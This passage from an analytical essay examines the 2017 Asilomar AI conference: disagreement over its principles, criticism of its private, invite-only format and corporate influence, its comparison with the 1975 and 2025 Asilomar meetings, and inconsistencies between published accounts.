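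Applause can also make agreement look wider than it is. Siskind acknowledged this when he wrote that the conference had spread the belief that everyone valued this research, and had done so "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

The Future of Life Institute's interviews with people who signed the principles support his doubt, because they show that two people could sign the same principle with different views of it. One principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle for nearly the opposite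 reason. He thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

Some guests still doubted that superintelligence was a serious danger. Etzioni, who had sat on the human-level AI panel, was still calling worry about it a fringe argument fourteen months later. The conference seems to have made the subject safe for AI researchers to discuss, but not to have persuaded them that the danger was serious.

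### The argument over a private meeting

The Future of Life Institute defends its invite-only conferences as a way to improve "coordination and collective thinking" about AI. It also says that meetings of experts from universities and industry can greatly improve common understanding.

The limits on what participants could report were mainly meant to let them speak candidly. A reader of Slate Star Codex found this secrecy "slightly mysterious" when it covered even praise for a moderator whom most guests could identify. Candour best justifies secrecy about the breakout groups, where an employee could support a principle that her employer might find awkward. It is a weaker reason for secrecy about the panels, because FLI filmed them and put them online.

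Bill Hibbard, who wrote about the safety and ethics of AI, objected that the guest list had affected the result. He had been at the Puerto Rico conference, but FLI didn't invite him to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that the principles include transparency only for cases where an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system, because many of its effects on people's lives would be too subtle for them to notice. Otherwise the public would have to "trust technology elites". He rejected the objection that disclosure would help criminals, arguing that a dangerous system depends more on data than on clever algorithms and that governments could detect it by how it gathers data. Hibbard and two colleagues had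 published an article in 2016 arguing for such transparency. He wrote that any of them could have made the case at Asilomar, and he refused to sign the principles.

The breakout groups added new principles, so it could have mattered who was there to argue. But Hibbard's proposal would also have needed the support of 90% of the participants, and one of them, Bostrom, used his talk to recommend that leading developers eventually withhold some of their science and algorithms.

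Critics also object to the influence of companies and donors. *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), by the Canadian researchers Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan, makes the most detailed case against the conference. It describes the organisers as an interconnected group of wealthy people and technology institutions, "all with vested financial interests in AI development". "Interconnected" is fair, since the same few donors supported the conference, the grants and several of the institutes represented. But "all" is an overstatement, because four of the seven members of the organising committee worked only at universities, and the sponsors included a grant-maker and an academic research centre.

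Lin's view that engineers can't hand over all their moral responsibility is also a reason to have them at the meeting. He told Conn that they need to be involved as early as possible. The biochemist Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, also wanted scientists to act early, but he meant scientists from publicly funded institutions. In a 2008 passage that Blue and Hogan quote, he warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By that standard it was already late for AI in 2017, when people from companies and AI laboratories were the largest group in FLI's booklet. If they had been left out, many of the people building AI would have had no part in the principles and little reason to follow them.

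Their presence still has a drawback. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), recorded some months after the conference, Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, said that organisations tend to define risk in ways that suit them. His example was a company that truthfully calls its extremely expensive drug low-risk by talking about side effects it doesn't have, but never mentions that only a few rich people will be able to buy it. The point applies to any meeting where an industry helps to list the dangers of its own product, though Maynard was not talking about Asilomar.

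As Blue and Hogan acknowledge, FLI published the talks and the principles, but outsiders could not influence the conference's agenda or discussion. FLI invited comments afterwards. Its page *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* linked to 14 articles, which readers could discuss, and 15 interviews. Moderators checked every comment and rejected any that did not address the topic in a "scientific and rational manner". The list of principles was already final, so readers' criticism could not change it.

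A public consultation would also have taken longer. CSER counted more than 1,500 signatories on 31 January, 23 days after the conference ended. Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, would probably not consider saving time a good enough reason to skip consultation. He said on FLI's podcast that decisions about technology are political as well as technical, and that the remedy is to "democratize them". Maynard added the practical argument that companies that ignore the public run into opposition later.

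Nobody seems to have defended the shortage of guests from outside the West. Siskind noticed it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped more partners "from around the world" would join the conversation.

The last major objection is that the conference paid too much attention to distant risks. Blue and Hogan write that it focused on "existential risks and doomsday speculations", and that this diverted attention from surveillance, racism, sexism and other harms that AI systems already cause. The timetable doesn't support the claim about focus, since superintelligence had three of the main conference's fifteen plenary hours, while economics and law had six. The objection is stronger as a claim about money and attention in general. Maynard worried that spending millions on a hypothetical problem could make people miss smaller catastrophes in the near future. Yampolskiy had told FLI that if researchers prepare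 for the worst and turn out to be wrong, they will still be in great shape, but that is true only if the preparation takes nothing away from other problems.

Lin gave Conn a more technical reason for caution. Under one of the principles, people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their "expected impact". Lin imagined a risk with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, and warned that very large numbers can "break the math". If such a risk would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives, less than from many ordinary dangers. If it would also prevent the births of 10¹⁶ future people (a figure chosen for illustration), the expected loss is 100 million lives, and the risk outweighs almost everything else. The principle leaves open whether to count future people, so Weld and Yampolskiy could both accept it and still set opposite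 priorities.

### The comparison with 1975

Several critics see the 2017 meeting, or AI governance in general, as a repeat of the biologists' 1975 conference. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI adopted the "Asilomar model", in which experts meet privately, agree on principles and leave the public and regulators to react. They cite the bioethics scholar Ben Hurlbut, who thinks this model gets democracy wrong because it lets the people who develop a technology decide which questions about it matter. Stilgoe makes a similar point in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, saying that in 1975 the researchers who would have to follow the rules also set the agenda. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from earlier technologies that AI needs continuing democratic oversight, and that self-policing by experts "is never enough".

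FLI hardly mentioned the biologists in print, so there is little evidence that it was deliberately copying them. People close to FLI had also examined the 1975 success story critically. MIRI's *New Report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's study, which drew partly on interviews with the biologists Berg and David Baltimore, as an attempt to check "whether that basic story is true". The biologists paused their own work before they met, but FLI did not call for a pause until 2023, six years after its conference. Its letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and was addressed mainly to other people's laboratories.

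Blue and Hogan also describe a third Asilomar meeting on biotechnology, held in 2000, at which many of the original organisers agreed that their model no longer worked because commercial interests had become too strong and opinions too polarised. They recommended bringing in more kinds of expertise and a wider range of values. FLI's guest list, which included economists, lawyers and philosophers, was closer to that advice than to the 1975 conference. Blue and Hogan do not think this is enough, because adding other kinds of experts still leaves out non-experts.

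The comparison came up again on the fiftieth anniversary of the biologists' meeting. In February 2025 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a session on the legacy of the 1975 meeting and on who takes part in discussions about AI. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025) summarises what Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor there, said at the session. In her view, the biologists discussed environmental and workplace safety because they understood those subjects, but neglected others, such as the consolidation of farming and the privatisation of knowledge, and public trust in science suffered. The same criticism would apply to an AI meeting that discussed only technical safety, but FLI's programme was broader.

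The anniversary conference at Asilomar, also in 2025, was mainly about biotechnology, with AI as one of five themes. The Making Science Public blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that the conference produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of participants. This threshold was almost the reverse of FLI's.

| | 1975 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 140–150 | About 150 | 300, from 25 countries |
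| Result | One consensus statement | 23 principles | 27 entreaties |
| Support needed | General agreement | 90% | 10% |

If all 146 people in FLI's count voted in 2017, 15 opponents could block a principle. In 2025, 30 supporters were enough to publish an entreaty. A high threshold favours statements that hardly anyone objects to. This helps to explain why both supporters and critics of the principles found them vague. Siskind called most of them platitudes, Lin called one broad and said another needed clearer terms, and Hibbard complained of "much ambiguity". People can publish sharper proposals under a lower threshold, but these may contradict one another.

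Making Science Public also distinguishes between promises and requests. In 1975 the biologists promised to limit their own experiments, and a year later the US National Institutes of Health turned that promise into official guidelines. A request only asks someone else to act, so it contains no promise for a regulator to enforce. Blue and Hogan describe the Asilomar AI Principles as a voluntary commitment by those who signed. But many of the principles say that something "should" happen without saying who should do it. This makes them similar to the requests of 2025, although FLI presented them as the position of a united group, as in 1975.

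### Where the accounts conflict

Some disagreements are easy to resolve. The Future of Humanity Institute dates the conference to 3–8 January, while Blue and Hogan say it lasted two and a half days. Only the longer period includes the grantee workshop.

Other statements by Blue and Hogan are wrong. They give the attendance as "over 1000", about seven times the real number, perhaps because they confused participants with signatories. They name Meredith Whittaker among the leading critics who were "conspicuously absent", but she is in both FLI's booklet and Conn's list of those present. Kate Crawford, whose later book they cite as evidence of the harms that the conference ignored, is also in both and sat on the conference's law panel. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute as absent, but it did not exist until 2021. These errors weaken their claim that nobody represented such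 concerns, though two or three people out of about 150 is still not many.

Writers also disagree about who attended the 1975 genetics conference. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* cites Berg's estimate that about 15% of the participants came from the media, which would be more than 20 people. According to the Ford School's summary, only scientists attended, while Blue and Hogan mention a "handful" of lawyers and journalists. If Berg was right, the press was much better represented there than at FLI's meeting, where only four people in the booklet came from media and the arts, including an actor.

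Participants' memories can also be uncertain. Lin told Conn he thought Harris had made one remark about perfect AI on the superintelligence panel, but he was not sure. Readers can check this against FLI's recording, but they can't check what Siskind's friends told him about their breakout groups, which were not recorded.

It is even harder to tell whether the conference changed anyone's mind about AI risk, because nobody seems to have independently surveyed the participants before and after it. The Future of Life Institute surveyed them twice, but it says both surveys were about the principles. The postdoc's story suggests that some researchers had already been worried for years, so the conference may have changed what they were willing to say in public more than what they believed.
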